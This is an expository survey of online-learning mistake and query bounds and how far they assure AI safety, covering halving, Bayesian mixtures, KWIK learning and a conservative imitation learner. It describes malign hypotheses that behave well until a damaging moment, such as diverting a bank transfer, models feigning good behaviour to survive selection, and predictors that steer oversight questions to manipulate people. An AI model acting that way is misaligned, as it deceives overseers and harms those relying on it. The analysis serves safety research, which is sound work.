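# Why mistake bounds that scale with the true hypothesis's prior weight give little safety assurance

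## Prior weight and the logarithmic mistake bound

A mistake bound is a proved upper limit on the total error a learning algorithm makes over its lifetime. Such bounds come from online learning theory, which studies algorithms that predict one observation at a time and find out the right answer after each prediction. Many of the bounds depend on a single number, the probability the algorithm assigned to the correct hypothesis before it saw any data. A higher probability gives a lower bound. A related result, a query bound, limits how often a learner asks a person what to do instead of acting on its own.

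Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, took an interest in these proofs because they worried that a system might behave well in every test and then fail when failure does the most damage. If a theorem limited a system to a handful of failures, whenever they came, a designer could try to build the system's surroundings to survive them. Paul Christiano, Michael Cohen, Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger are the main parties to the dispute over how much safety such theorems can provide. Much of the dispute is about how small the prior probability of the correct hypothesis is in practice.

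### Hypotheses and their weights

*How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) introduces online prediction with the example of weather forecasting. Every morning a forecaster hears the predictions of a fixed set of experts, then predicts whether it will rain. In the evening the forecaster learns the answer, and everyone gets a score. The analysis assumes nothing about what produces the weather and covers every possible sequence of wet and dry days. No method can guarantee better results than random guessing under these conditions, so the forecaster aims to do almost as well as the best expert.

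In alignment, hypotheses take the place of the experts. A hypothesis is a complete rule that assigns probabilities to the next observation, given everything seen so far. Two examples are "it rains with probability 0.3 every day" and "today's weather repeats yesterday's". The observation can also be the next action of a person the learner is supposed to copy.

The prior weight of a hypothesis, written w, is the probability the learner assigns to it before seeing any data. The posterior weight is its probability after the learner updates on the data. Suppose a learner considers two hypotheses about the weather. Under the first, the probability of rain is 0.9 every day, and under the second it is 0.3. Their prior weights are 1/4 and 3/4. When it rains, the learner multiplies each weight by the probability of rain under that hypothesis, which gives 0.225 for both, and rescales the weights to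 add up to one. Each hypothesis now has a posterior weight of 1/2. After a second rainy day, their posterior weights are 3/4 and 1/4.

Theoretical work often uses a simplicity prior, which sets each hypothesis's weight by its description length, the number of bits needed to write it in some fixed programming language. A hypothesis of K bits gets a prior weight of about 2 to the power minus K, so a ten-bit hypothesis gets roughly one in a thousand and a twenty-bit hypothesis roughly one in a million. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang explains the powers of two by considering a universal computer that reads random bits. The chance that those bits begin with a particular K-bit code is exactly 2 to the minus K.

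Under such a prior, every added clause lowers a hypothesis's weight. "Wet and dry days alternate" is a short program. "Wet and dry days alternate until day 5,000, and after that every day is dry" needs the same program plus the number 5,000, which takes 13 bits, so its prior weight is lower by a factor of roughly 8,000. But the two rules agree on the first 5,000 days, so no observation in that time changes the ratio of their weights.

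A malign hypothesis predicts correctly until a false prediction would serve some aim of its own. If software is learning to copy a bank clerk, for example, the true hypothesis describes what the clerk does, and a malign one gives identical predictions for every routine payment. At the first transfer large enough to be worth stealing, the malign hypothesis predicts that the clerk would send the money to a different account. A hypothesis can have an "aim" in this sense if it is a program that contains something like a planning agent, whose choices determine the predictions. Whether such hypotheses would carry much prior weight is disputed.

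Nearly all the bounds below also need realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers and has a prior weight above zero. For example, if wet and dry days alternate, a learner that considers only fixed daily probabilities of rain violates this assumption and will never learn the pattern, however much data it sees. In *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, Hutter regards the assumption as very weak if the learner considers every computable probability distribution, because he holds that all valid physical theories are computable. However, no computer can calculate the resulting predictions exactly.

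### The halving argument

The simplest mistake bound applies to hypotheses that make definite yes-or-no predictions. *The Weighted Majority Algorithm* (Littlestone and Warmuth, 1992) describes a learner called the Halving Algorithm. Barzdin and Freivalds had already studied this type of scheme in the early 1970s. The learner predicts whatever most of its remaining hypotheses predict, then discards those that were wrong. If the hypotheses have unequal prior weights, it follows the weighted majority.

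The proof takes a few lines. The weights start with a total of 1. Whenever the learner makes a mistake, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight were wrong along with it, and all of them go. After m mistakes, then, at most 2 to the minus m of the original weight is left. The true hypothesis never errs, so it is still there with its original weight w. Hence w is at most 2 to the minus m, which is the same as

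m ≤ log2(1/w).

With eight hypotheses weighted 1/8 each, the bound is log2(8) = 3 mistakes. An unlucky learner can reach it if the hypotheses differ only on three days and cover all eight combinations of wet and dry on those days. All three days turn out to be wet. On the first, four hypotheses predict rain and four do not. The learner breaks the tie the wrong way, makes a mistake, and discards the four that were wrong. The same happens on the second day, which leaves two hypotheses, and on the third, which leaves one. The learner has then made three mistakes and makes no more, because the remaining hypothesis is always right.

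A better algorithm would not help in general. Littlestone and Warmuth construct a sequence of hypotheses such that an adversary can force any deterministic learner given the first n of them to make log2(n) mistakes, rounded down.

With unequal prior weights, the mistake bound depends on the weight of the true hypothesis. If that weight is 1/2, the learner makes at most one mistake; if it is 1/64, at most six. Under a simplicity prior, the bound for a true hypothesis of K bits is about K mistakes. Let M_i be the maximum number of mistakes allowed if hypothesis i is true. Littlestone and Warmuth show that suitable prior weights can guarantee all these bounds at once if the sum of 2^(-M_i) is below 2. If the hypotheses can disagree in every possible combination, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a set of bounds that exceeds this limit. A low bound for one hypothesis therefore requires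 higher bounds for others.

The proof does not depend on when the three days fall. They could be days 1, 2 and 3, or days 10, 10,000 and 10 million. A learner that has made no mistakes for many years may therefore still make all of them later.

The Halving Algorithm is also brittle, because it permanently discards the best hypothesis if that hypothesis errs even once. Littlestone and Warmuth instead reduce the weight of a wrong hypothesis by some factor. If the factor is one half, and the best of n equally weighted hypotheses errs m times, the learner errs at most about 2.4 × (log2(n) + m) times. With eight hypotheses, the best of which errs twice, the limit is about twelve errors. This bound does not assume realizability, so it holds for any sequence of observations even if every hypothesis is false, but it grows with the number of errors the best hypothesis makes.

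### The bound for a Bayesian mixture

Probabilistic hypotheses usually lose weight gradually rather than being eliminated. The natural learner for them predicts with a Bayesian mixture, which averages all the hypotheses' probabilities, weighting each by its hypothesis's posterior weight. In the two-hypothesis example above, after one rainy day, the mixture gives rain a probability of ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.3 = 0.6.

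The error at one step is the sum, over all possible observations, of the squared difference between the true hypothesis's probability and the mixture's. Ray Solomonoff, who founded this theory of prediction in the 1960s, proved in 1978 that the expected total error over all time is at most ln(1/w), where w is the true hypothesis's prior weight. Hutter extended the result to any finite set of possible observations and any countable set of hypotheses.

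The proof uses relative entropy, which measures how much the mixture ξ differs from the true hypothesis μ. It is the average, under μ, of the logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to ξ's.

1. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence x is a sum, one of whose terms is w × μ(x), and none of the other terms is negative. So ξ(x) ≥ w × μ(x) for every sequence.
2. The ratio μ(x)/ξ(x) therefore never exceeds 1/w, and its logarithm never exceeds ln(1/w). The average of that logarithm, which is the relative entropy over the whole sequence, cannot exceed ln(1/w) either.
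3. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the relative entropy of the whole is the sum of the expected relative entropies of the steps.
4. At each step the squared error is no larger than the relative entropy. Adding up the steps gives the bound.

The first line shows that the mixture assigns any data at least w times the probability that the true hypothesis assigns them. This lower bound plays the same role as the fact that the true hypothesis is never discarded in the halving argument.

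For eight equally weighted hypotheses, the total is at most ln(8), or 2.08. For a true hypothesis of ten bits, it is at most about 6.9. These totals are small, but they are sums of squares, so they leave room for many moderate errors. According to Poland and Hutter's *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, the expected number of times a predicted probability is off by more than ε is at most the total divided by ε squared. In the ten-bit case, that allows up to 693 errors larger than 0.1 and up to 27 larger than 0.5.

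Hutter also bounds the number of errors made by a learner that always predicts the observation with the highest probability under the mixture. If the truth is deterministic, the learner errs at most 2 ln(1/w) times. For eight hypotheses, that is four errors, one more than the halving argument allows. If the truth is random, even a forecaster who knew it would sometimes be wrong, so the theorem limits how many more errors the learner should expect than that forecaster. This limit grows only with the square root of the forecaster's expected error count. If the forecaster expects to make 1,000 errors and the true hypothesis has ten bits, the learner should expect at most about 174 more.

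### Predicting with the single best hypothesis

Averaging over every hypothesis takes a lot of computation. The obvious shortcut is maximum a posteriori (MAP) prediction, which uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight. Poland and Hutter study it as a form of the minimum description length principle, because under a simplicity prior the chosen hypothesis is the one that gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. They find that the total squared error is still finite, but the limit is of order 1/w, compared with ln(1/w) for the mixture. For a true hypothesis of twenty bits, that is over a million instead of about 14.

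A list of hypotheses that fail one after another shows that this gap is real. Suppose there are eight hypotheses with equal prior weight, and the true one predicts rain every day. The first false hypothesis predicts dry weather from day 1, the second predicts rain on day 1 and dry weather after that, the third predicts two days of rain and then dry weather, and so on up to the seventh. A MAP learner that breaks ties badly follows the first hypothesis on day 1 and errs, follows the second on day 2 and errs again, and so makes seven mistakes in seven days. In their algorithms lecture notes, *Weighted Majority, Mistake Bound Model, and Winnow Algorithm*, Gupta and Kuppili (2007) show that following one surviving expert at a time leads to n − 1 mistakes with n experts in the worst case.

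On the same seven days, a majority vote errs at most once. Seven of the eight hypotheses predict rain on day 1, six of the remaining seven do on day 2, and the vote is right every time until day 7, when the two remaining hypotheses disagree. Each mistake by the majority eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, whereas a mistake by a MAP learner may eliminate only the hypothesis it was following. That hypothesis can have a weight as small as w, and a total weight of 1 allows about 1/w such losses. In Poland and Hutter's version of the example, the predictor hedges evenly between wet and dry each day, and its total squared error with N hypotheses is (N − 1)/2, so their bound cannot be improved by more than a constant factor.

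The inverse bound matters because MAP prediction is closer than the mixture to what engineers do. Poland and Hutter compare MAP prediction to ordinary neural network training with a complexity penalty, where the engineer searches for one good model and predicts with that model alone. The worst case need not be the usual one, and in *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* they go on to ask for which sets of hypotheses MAP prediction does about as well as the mixture.

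Even a learner that averages over every hypothesis keeps the logarithmic mistake bound only if it averages exactly. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected log loss, on data drawn from the mixture, is within η bits of the mixture's. If the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the predictor's total squared error can be of order log(1/w) + η/w, and they prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. For η = 0.01 and w = 2⁻²⁰, the first term is 20 and the second is about 10,500.

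The construction takes an opening stretch of data that is very improbable under the mixture but certain under one hypothesis, and replaces the predictions after it with coin flips. Data from the mixture rarely begin this way, so the extra error, averaged over hypotheses by prior weight, is only of order η. If that one hypothesis is true, however, the learner is certain to see the opening and then predict by coin flip. A predictor with excellent average loss can therefore still be very bad when the true hypothesis has little prior weight.

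### The hope of riding out a few errors

*Handling adversarial errors* (Christiano, 2016) describes how bounds of this kind might serve safety. Christiano objects to the division engineers like to make between a training period, in which a system learns, and a later period, in which it works. Some features of the world will always be missing from the training data, so nobody can say that the learning is finished. One can often prove that the learner will not make too many mistakes in total, but it is hard to prove much about when it will make them.

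He sees three ways to respond. The first is to give up supervised learning (training a system on examples with known answers), but it works too well in practice for that to be attractive. The second is to understand it deeply enough to control when errors occur, but he doubts that the statements one would want to prove are even true. The third, which he prefers because it is by far the least demanding, is to build systems that withstand a small number of failures at the worst possible times.

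Christiano offers two scenarios in which errors might come at the worst times, and admits that both are outlandish. In the first, a selection process keeps whichever models perform well, and one of them has something like a survival instinct and performs well only in order to survive. If the selection pressure is removed, or the model gets another way to survive, its behaviour may change. The second scenario involves Bayesian learners and what he calls "skeptical" hypotheses, which differ greatly from the truth yet make the same predictions in almost all cases. His example is the hypothesis that the world is a simulation whose operators are about to switch it off or change its character. Hardly any evidence bears on this hypothesis, so if it starts out almost as likely as the truth, it stays that way.

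Suppose an AI system acts strangely because it expects the simulation to end in a few minutes. When the simulation does not end, the strange hypothesis loses weight and the true one gains it. This can happen several times, but the bound limits how many, provided that the true hypothesis had a reasonable prior weight. A system that can tolerate that many worst-case errors would be safe without anyone having to work out which strange hypotheses the learner entertains.

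The argument depends on the true hypothesis having "reasonable prior weight". Christiano grants that there are bigger problems if the system is very confident that it lives in a simulation, or if the selection process never finds a model that performs reliably. He sets these aside as failures of the learning algorithm, though he allows that designing good learning algorithms may be the hardest part of the problem. The argument also covers only errors that a system can survive. Alignment researchers call an error a catastrophe if it is so bad that it must not happen even once, and a limit of three mistakes doesn't help if the first is a catastrophe.

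Christiano also cautions that the proofs assume the learner finds out about its errors and keeps learning from them. If developers train a system for a month and then release a frozen copy, the guarantee no longer holds, because the copy may repeat the same error indefinitely. Occasional feedback preserves the guarantee but weakens it. If people check a random 1% of decisions, each counted mistake stands for about 100 bad decisions, because on average 99 go unchecked before one is caught and corrected. A bound of ten mistakes then allows about 1,000 bad decisions, and the bound of three for the eight hypotheses above allows about 300.

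Random checks can do much worse than that if they seldom land where the error is. Christiano shows this with an earlier proposal of his, using a system that answers whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd. To check the answer, a person asks the system the same question about each half of the range, rewards it if the three answers are consistent, picks one half at random, and repeats until the question concerns a single number that can be checked by hand. Suppose the system's only error is treating 1 as prime. Its final answer is then wrong, but its answers are consistent at every level, so a check exposes the error only when the random path ends at 1, about once in 8,000 runs. This counts as only one mistake by the learner. Christiano concludes that such a scheme needs a way to steer checks towards the cases most likely to surprise the learner.

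## Why ruling out a single fatal mistake multiplies the questions a learner must ask

A mistake bound counts a misprinted receipt and a ruinous bank transfer as one error each, so it cannot rule out a catastrophe. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Continuous Spaces by Asking for Help* (2024), most guarantees of this kind assume that the learner can recover from every mistake. Without that assumption, a designer needs another way to prevent fatal mistakes. The learner can rehearse catastrophes in a harmless setting or ask a person when it is unsure, but both can take an enormous amount of work.

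### Errors of unequal cost

Christiano's *low stakes alignment* describes the case where a limit on total error is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of decisions matters much. Suppose one decision can change the outcome by at most ρ, and the system makes k decisions in the time developers need to retrain it on new data. The goal is to lose no more than about ρ × k × √T over T decisions, compared with a system that always behaves as intended. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and a million decisions, that is a loss of about 10,000, or 0.01 per decision. But if a single decision can destroy a million units of value, the same formula allows a loss of about 10 billion, which is far more than everything at stake.

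The errors may also fall on the decisions that matter. In *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano imagines a predictor whose total score is guaranteed to be about as good as a person's, but which is much better than any person at predicting some trivial detail. Each success with the detail puts the predictor one point ahead of the person, and each important decision it gets completely wrong loses it one point. If it gains 500 points on trivia, it can get 500 important decisions wrong and still match the person's total.

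Christiano considers this a very unnatural way for a predictor to behave. He suggests a stronger guarantee that the predictor must also do about as well as a person who can consult it. Such a person would accept its answers on trivia and use ordinary judgement for important decisions. He calls this unsatisfying. The guarantee also still limits only the total error, so it could allow a few fatal mistakes.

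### Rehearsing catastrophes

In 2016 Christiano proposed a model of learning in which a single catastrophe counts as failure. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. An oracle can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, even if the episode never took place. For a simple system, the oracle could be a person. The agent cannot consult the oracle during a real episode, because nobody has time to review every action in advance. The agent's performance has two measures, the probability that it ever causes a catastrophe and its total reward if it does not.

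Christiano assumes that some policy (a rule for choosing actions) avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. This would be false if the oracle judged only by outcomes, because some environments end in disaster no matter how the agent acts. So the oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that people could expect it to cope. Powerful agents are harder to judge because a dangerous action may look harmless to a person, so Christiano wants the judge to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent.

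With unlimited access to the oracle, a designer can train any competent online learner to avoid catastrophe. Before each real episode, the designer runs the learner in every possible environment. If a run ends in catastrophe, the designer adds its transcript to the training data with a reward of −1 and starts the search again. The real episode begins once the search finds no catastrophes. The number of restarts is at most the time the learner needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of episodes. A limit on mistakes is useful here because the mistakes happen only in the trial runs.

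The problem is the number of possible environments. If an episode has 100 steps and the agent sees one of two things at each step, there are 2^100 possible sequences of observations. A computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to get through them all.

As a substitute, Christiano considers training a second learner to act as the environment and rewarding it whenever it provokes a catastrophe. If this adversary cannot provoke one in a fixed number of games, the designer hopes that the real world will not either. Christiano thinks the method has serious problems and cannot work on its own. For example, a malign hypothesis might cause a catastrophe only after a signal that the adversary cannot produce, such as a genuine news report from a later date.

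A good guess about where catastrophes lie would shorten the search. *Online Learning 2* develops an idea from the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor for bandit problems, in which a learner tries several options, called arms, to find the best. Here the arms are policies. The learner first explores where catastrophes do no harm, such as in a simulation, and then commits to one policy for real use.

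If one input in 10^20 leads a policy to catastrophe, a tester who draws inputs at random should expect to need about 10^20 draws to find one. Taylor's learner instead draws them from a guess about which inputs are dangerous for each policy. The guess needs a "grain of truth", meaning that for some known number a, it must give every dangerous input at least 1/a of the probability that the input has among actual catastrophes. If a is 1,000, about one test in a thousand will find a dangerous input, however rare such inputs are in ordinary use. The number of tests in the proof grows with the square of a, though a commenter on the post says the square is almost certainly unnecessary.

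The result also assumes that at least one policy carries no risk of catastrophe and that the learner knows how often each input occurs in ordinary use. According to the post, a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and input may be very difficult to find. For a malign hypothesis, the guess would have to give reasonable probability to the occasion on which the hypothesis errs. If the system can escape from the simulation, the exploration phase is not safe either.

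### Learners that can say "I don't know"

If a learner can ask a person for the answer, nobody has to predict where the danger lies. The standard model of learning with such questions is KWIK learning, introduced in *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) for problems where a learner's choices affect what it gets to see. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction or says "I don't know" and is shown the answer. The whole run fails if any prediction is more than a small distance ε from the correct value, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit δ. An adversary chooses the true hypothesis and the inputs, and the learner tries to ask as few questions as possible. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes KWIK learning as the case where a mistake carries an infinite penalty and a question carries a finite one.

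Li and colleagues give a simple method for a finite set of hypotheses and answers without noise. The learner answers when all the remaining hypotheses agree and asks for the correct answer when any two disagree. Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with |H| hypotheses asks at most |H| − 1 questions. In their example, one customer at a bar starts fights and another prevents them, so a fight breaks out if the first is present without the second. With 20 customers there are over a million possible groups, but only 380 ways to choose the two people, so the learner can predict every fight after at most 379 questions.

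A majority vote over the same 380 hypotheses makes at most eight mistakes, by the halving argument. The number of questions is much larger because a question may eliminate only one hypothesis.

Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, give an example of how wide the gap can be. In a version with bottles, exactly one of 1,024 contains poison, and the learner must classify each as safe or poisoned. A learner that always answers "safe" makes one mistake, at the poisoned bottle, and then knows the contents of all the others. A learner that must avoid this mistake has to ask about each bottle until it knows which one is poisoned. This can take 1,023 questions, because each "safe" answer eliminates only one hypothesis, that this bottle was poisoned.

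Sayedi and colleagues also give a general condition under which no method can improve on |H| − 1 questions. The condition is that every group of two or more hypotheses has some input on which exactly one member disagrees with the rest. An adversary can then keep choosing such inputs, so that each question eliminates only one hypothesis.

A learner must ask even more questions when the answers are random. Suppose a clerk approves a certain kind of loan with some fixed probability. The method of Li and colleagues needs 185 answers to estimate that probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, and more than 18,000 to estimate it to within 0.01. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) show in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* that Bayesian prediction also works in the KWIK framework, with limits on the number of questions that match the best known at the time.

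### The price of the last mistake

A learner that is allowed a few mistakes can avoid most of the questions it would have to ask if it were allowed none. Suppose it has a million hypotheses and is allowed one mistake. In Sayedi and colleagues' algorithm, the learner counts how many of the remaining hypotheses disagree with the majority on each input. If fewer than 1,000 disagree, it predicts with the majority, and otherwise it asks.

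Every question then eliminates at least 1,000 hypotheses, so the learner asks at most 1,000 questions before its first mistake. If it does make a mistake, the truth was in the minority, and fewer than 1,000 hypotheses are left. From then on it asks at every disagreement, which takes fewer than 1,000 further questions. The total is below 2,000, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces it to about √(2|H|), or 1,414. In general, a learner that may make k mistakes needs at most

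(k + 1) × |H|^(1/(k+1))

questions. If k is at least log2(|H|), it needs none, because it can simply follow the majority. For a million hypotheses, log2(|H|) is just under 20.

| Mistakes allowed | Upper limit on questions, for a million hypotheses |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | about 1,414 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 |

Reducing the number of allowed mistakes from twenty to one adds about 1,400 questions, and reducing it to zero can add nearly a million more. Sayedi and colleagues compare this to the puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. Someone with two eggs and 100 floors needs about 14 drops, because the first egg can skip floors. If they have only one egg, they have to try every floor in turn, since the first break ends the search.

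Some sets of hypotheses have a structure that lets a learner avoid mistakes with fewer questions. Suppose a fight breaks out whenever at least one of several unknown troublemakers is in the bar. With 20 customers, the standard limit is 20 mistakes. Sayedi and colleagues give an efficient method that makes at most ten mistakes, and at most 20 mistakes and questions combined. But if the learner may make no mistakes, the number of questions it needs can grow exponentially with the number of customers. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) gives an optimal algorithm for trading mistakes against questions, which uses such structure and also works for infinite sets of hypotheses.

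If all hypotheses in H have equal prior weight, the true one has weight w = 1/|H|. A learner that must never make a mistake may then need to ask 1/w − 1 questions, while the halving bound on mistakes is only log2(1/w). Under a simplicity prior, each extra bit in the true hypothesis's description roughly halves w, so a limit of order 1/w roughly doubles.

### Asking when predictors disagree

Christiano had been looking for ways to get human answers where they would be most informative. In *active learning for opaque predictors*, he distinguishes errors that persist because nobody checks them from a small number of catastrophic errors. He focuses on the persistent errors, which he considers more important and more fundamental. His example is again the simulation hypothesis, now with an adversary running the simulation. This hypothesis may disagree with the truth on only a handful of strategically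 chosen questions. A single human answer to one of them would eliminate it, but such a question is difficult to find in time.

*An open theoretical question relevant to AI control* gives a numerical example of this problem. A system answers 100,000 questions a day, and a person has time to answer just one of them. A day is bad if any of the system's answers is unacceptable. Suppose the predictor's total loss over all time is at most ten bits worse than a good enough predictor's. If the person picks questions at random, there can still be a million bad days. Christiano does not think any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000 (2^10, where the exponent is the ten bits of loss), because there might be that many equally probable hypotheses, each with one peculiar prediction.

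If the predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses and at least one in 1,000 is good enough, asking about the most disputed question each day achieves this figure. Christiano did not know how to do the same with a predictor whose hypotheses nobody can inspect.

Searching for disputed questions also carries a risk, which Taylor's *A scheme for safely handling a mixture of good and bad predictors* tries to avoid. Suppose a system has n predictors of a person's answers, of which one is good and the others may be arbitrarily evil. If the system searches for questions on which the predictors disagree, an evil predictor can deliberately disagree about a strange question so that the system asks the person that question. The question itself might do harm, for example by manipulating the person.

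Taylor therefore takes questions only as they come up in ordinary use. If the predictors that have scored well so far roughly agree, the system gives their answer. If they disagree significantly, it asks the person, gives the person's answer and updates the scores. An evil predictor can still answer well until a particular question comes up and then answer badly, but a question that would have come up anyway is unlikely to be dangerous.

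The scheme assumes that one predictor is good and that the rest of the system produces harmless questions. Taylor hoped to prove that the number of questions put to the person would be not much more than linear. The predictors might also disagree when the system cannot safely wait for a person to answer. As a partial remedy, Taylor suggests searching for likely disagreements in advance, with a method too weak to find questions that an evil predictor has carefully designed.

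### Seven against one

Christiano later gave an example in which a logarithmic number of questions is not enough for a learner in this position. He gave it in the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), in which Michael Cohen presents an imitation learner that asks for help when plausible hypotheses disagree. The example has N hypotheses about a person, one of which is true, and N decisions, any of which might be catastrophic.

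Suppose N = 8 and the person is a bank clerk who must send each of eight large transfers to one of two accounts. For seven of the transfers, the true hypothesis and six of the seven malign ones predict the correct account. The malign hypothesis that predicts the wrong account is different each time. For the remaining transfer, which could come at any point in the sequence, all seven malign hypotheses predict the wrong account, and sending the money there ruins the bank.

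At the first transfer, seven hypotheses agree and one disagrees. The one that disagrees is wrong if this is an ordinary transfer, but it is the true hypothesis if this is the fatal one. All eight have the same prior weight and have made no predictions yet, so the learner cannot tell the two cases apart and must ask. The same problem arises at the next transfer, and Christiano concludes that the learner has to ask about all N decisions.

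Cohen agreed with the conclusion but replied that the symmetry is not quite exact, because the answers eliminate some hypotheses. Suppose the fatal transfer is the fifth. The first four answers have eliminated four malign hypotheses, and the remaining three outnumber the true hypothesis three to one. The learner asks a fifth question, eliminates all three and needs no further help. In the worst case it asks seven questions, which is the |H| − 1 given by Li and colleagues.

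A learner that follows the majority and never asks would make at most one mistake on the same eight transfers, within the halving bound of three, but here that mistake sends the money to the wrong account on the fatal transfer. With 1,024 hypotheses, a majority vote would still make at most one mistake, while the cautious learner might have to ask 1,023 questions. The number of questions grows as 1/w, and Christiano remarks that the logarithmic dependence researchers usually aim for does not seem possible here. Cohen compares this to the 1/w bound for MAP prediction.

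Cohen also thought the example very unrealistic for the start of learning. Most false hypotheses are bad at prediction. If the first observation were a paragraph of text, he would expect at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth to have predicted something else. As long as that continues, each answer eliminates a large share of them, and the number of questions grows only logarithmically. Elimination slows once the remaining hypotheses can all predict correctly but err on purpose, each at a different time.

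Christiano accepted that learning would be logarithmic for a while, but replied that this phase must end if there are any malign hypotheses. He added that if safety depends mainly on the early phase, the theorem about the number of questions does not help much, and the argument about that phase needs its own proof. Cohen agreed, and said it might be very hard to formalise the argument as anything more than an additional assumption.

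## The conservative imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda

Christiano used his eight transfers to challenge the algorithm that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) describe in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The algorithm copies a person, called the demonstrator.

Earlier theory of imitation learning assumed that the learner's environment resets after each attempt. Cohen and colleagues wanted results for environments that never reset. Their example is a sales representative who writes to potential clients and can't start any of those relationships over. In such an environment, one mistake can lead to situations that the demonstrator would never have reached, where the learner has nothing to copy. The algorithm therefore has no separate training period. The demonstrator remains available indefinitely, and the learner queries the demonstrator less and less often.

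### One step of the algorithm

The hypotheses here predict the demonstrator's actions. At every step, the learner does four things:

1. It updates the posterior weights on the demonstrator's actions. Actions that the learner chose itself don't count, because they carry no information about the demonstrator.
2. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and forms the top set. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. The designer chooses α, a number between 0 and 1.
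3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than one. With the leftover probability, the learner asks the demonstrator, who then chooses the action.

Suppose the learner copies a bank clerk and has three hypotheses about whether the clerk will approve or refuse a payment.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of approving | Probability of refusing |
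|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Let α be 0.2. Hypothesis A qualifies for the top set automatically. B qualifies too, because it has one third of the combined weight of A and B (0.3 of 0.9). C doesn't, because it has only 0.1 of the total weight of 1, which is less than α. The learner takes each action with its lowest probability under A or B, so it approves with probability 0.7 and refuses with probability 0.1. It asks the clerk with the remaining probability of 0.2.

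If α is 0.05 instead, C also qualifies. The lowest probability for each action is now 0.1, so the learner asks with probability 0.8. If it asks and the clerk approves, the posterior weights become about 0.71, 0.28 and 0.01, and C no longer qualifies. If the next payment is similar, the learner asks with a probability of only 0.2.

A smaller α makes the learner more careful and more dependent on the demonstrator. The top set never has more than 1/α members. If any member gives an action zero probability, the learner will not take that action unless the demonstrator chooses it.

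### The five theorems

All five theorems assume realizability. Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis about the demonstrator, k the number of possible actions, and S = k × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The theorem on limited querying states that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most S, where θ is the probability that the learner asks a question at a given step. This allows infinitely many questions if they become rarer. For example, if θ is 1/√t at step t, the cubes add up to about 2.6, but the learner still asks roughly 2,000 questions on average in the first million steps. In general, the expected number of questions in the first t steps is at most S^(1/3) × t^(2/3), so a thousand times as many steps allow a hundred times as many questions.

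According to the next theorem, the true hypothesis stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. If α is one hundredth of w, that probability is at least 99%. The remaining three theorems apply only if the true hypothesis does stay in the top set.

In that case, the learner's policy converges to the demonstrator's. The gap between the two policies at each step is the difference between the probability that the learner chooses an action by itself and the probability that the demonstrator would choose it, summed over all actions. The expected sum of the cubes of these gaps over all time is at most S / (1 − α/w).

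The last two theorems also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, meaning that neither the demonstrator nor the environment reacts to who chose an action. A customer who complained only about payments that software had approved would violate this condition.

The KL bound limits the relative entropy, also called the KL divergence, between what happens when the imitator acts and what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted all along. Roughly, this is the amount of evidence an observer of the first t steps should expect to get that the imitator was acting. It is at most

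S^(1/3) × t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w).

The limit grows more slowly than t, so the average per step tends to zero, but the total does not. Cohen confirmed in the discussion below *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that no amount of data brings this limit to zero.

The final theorem, on preserving unlikeliness, takes any event that could happen within t steps and would have probability p if the demonstrator acted the whole time. With R = t²S/(27p), the probability that the event happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis stays in the top set is at most

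t²S / (ln R − 3 ln ln(1 + R^(1/3)))³.

This limit approaches zero as p does, but very slowly. Once p is tiny, squaring it divides the limit by only about eight. The theorem holds however bad the event is. Cohen and colleagues see this as an advantage over earlier work, which assumed a maximum loss, because a demonstrator may have an arbitrarily good reason for never doing something.

If the demonstrator would never cause the event, p is zero and so is the limit. The imitator can then cause the event only if the true hypothesis leaves the top set, which happens with probability at most α/w.

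### Why the truth stays and the questions become rare

The proof that the truth stays in the top set uses the inverse of the truth's posterior weight. This inverse may rise or fall each time the demonstrator acts, but its expected value does not rise. In the example above, suppose A is true, so the inverse starts at 1/0.6, or 1.67. If the clerk approves, which has probability 0.9, the weight of A rises to 0.71 and the inverse falls to 1.41. If the clerk refuses, the weight falls to 0.25 and the inverse rises to 4. The expected inverse is 0.9 × 1.41 + 0.1 × 4, which is still 1.67.

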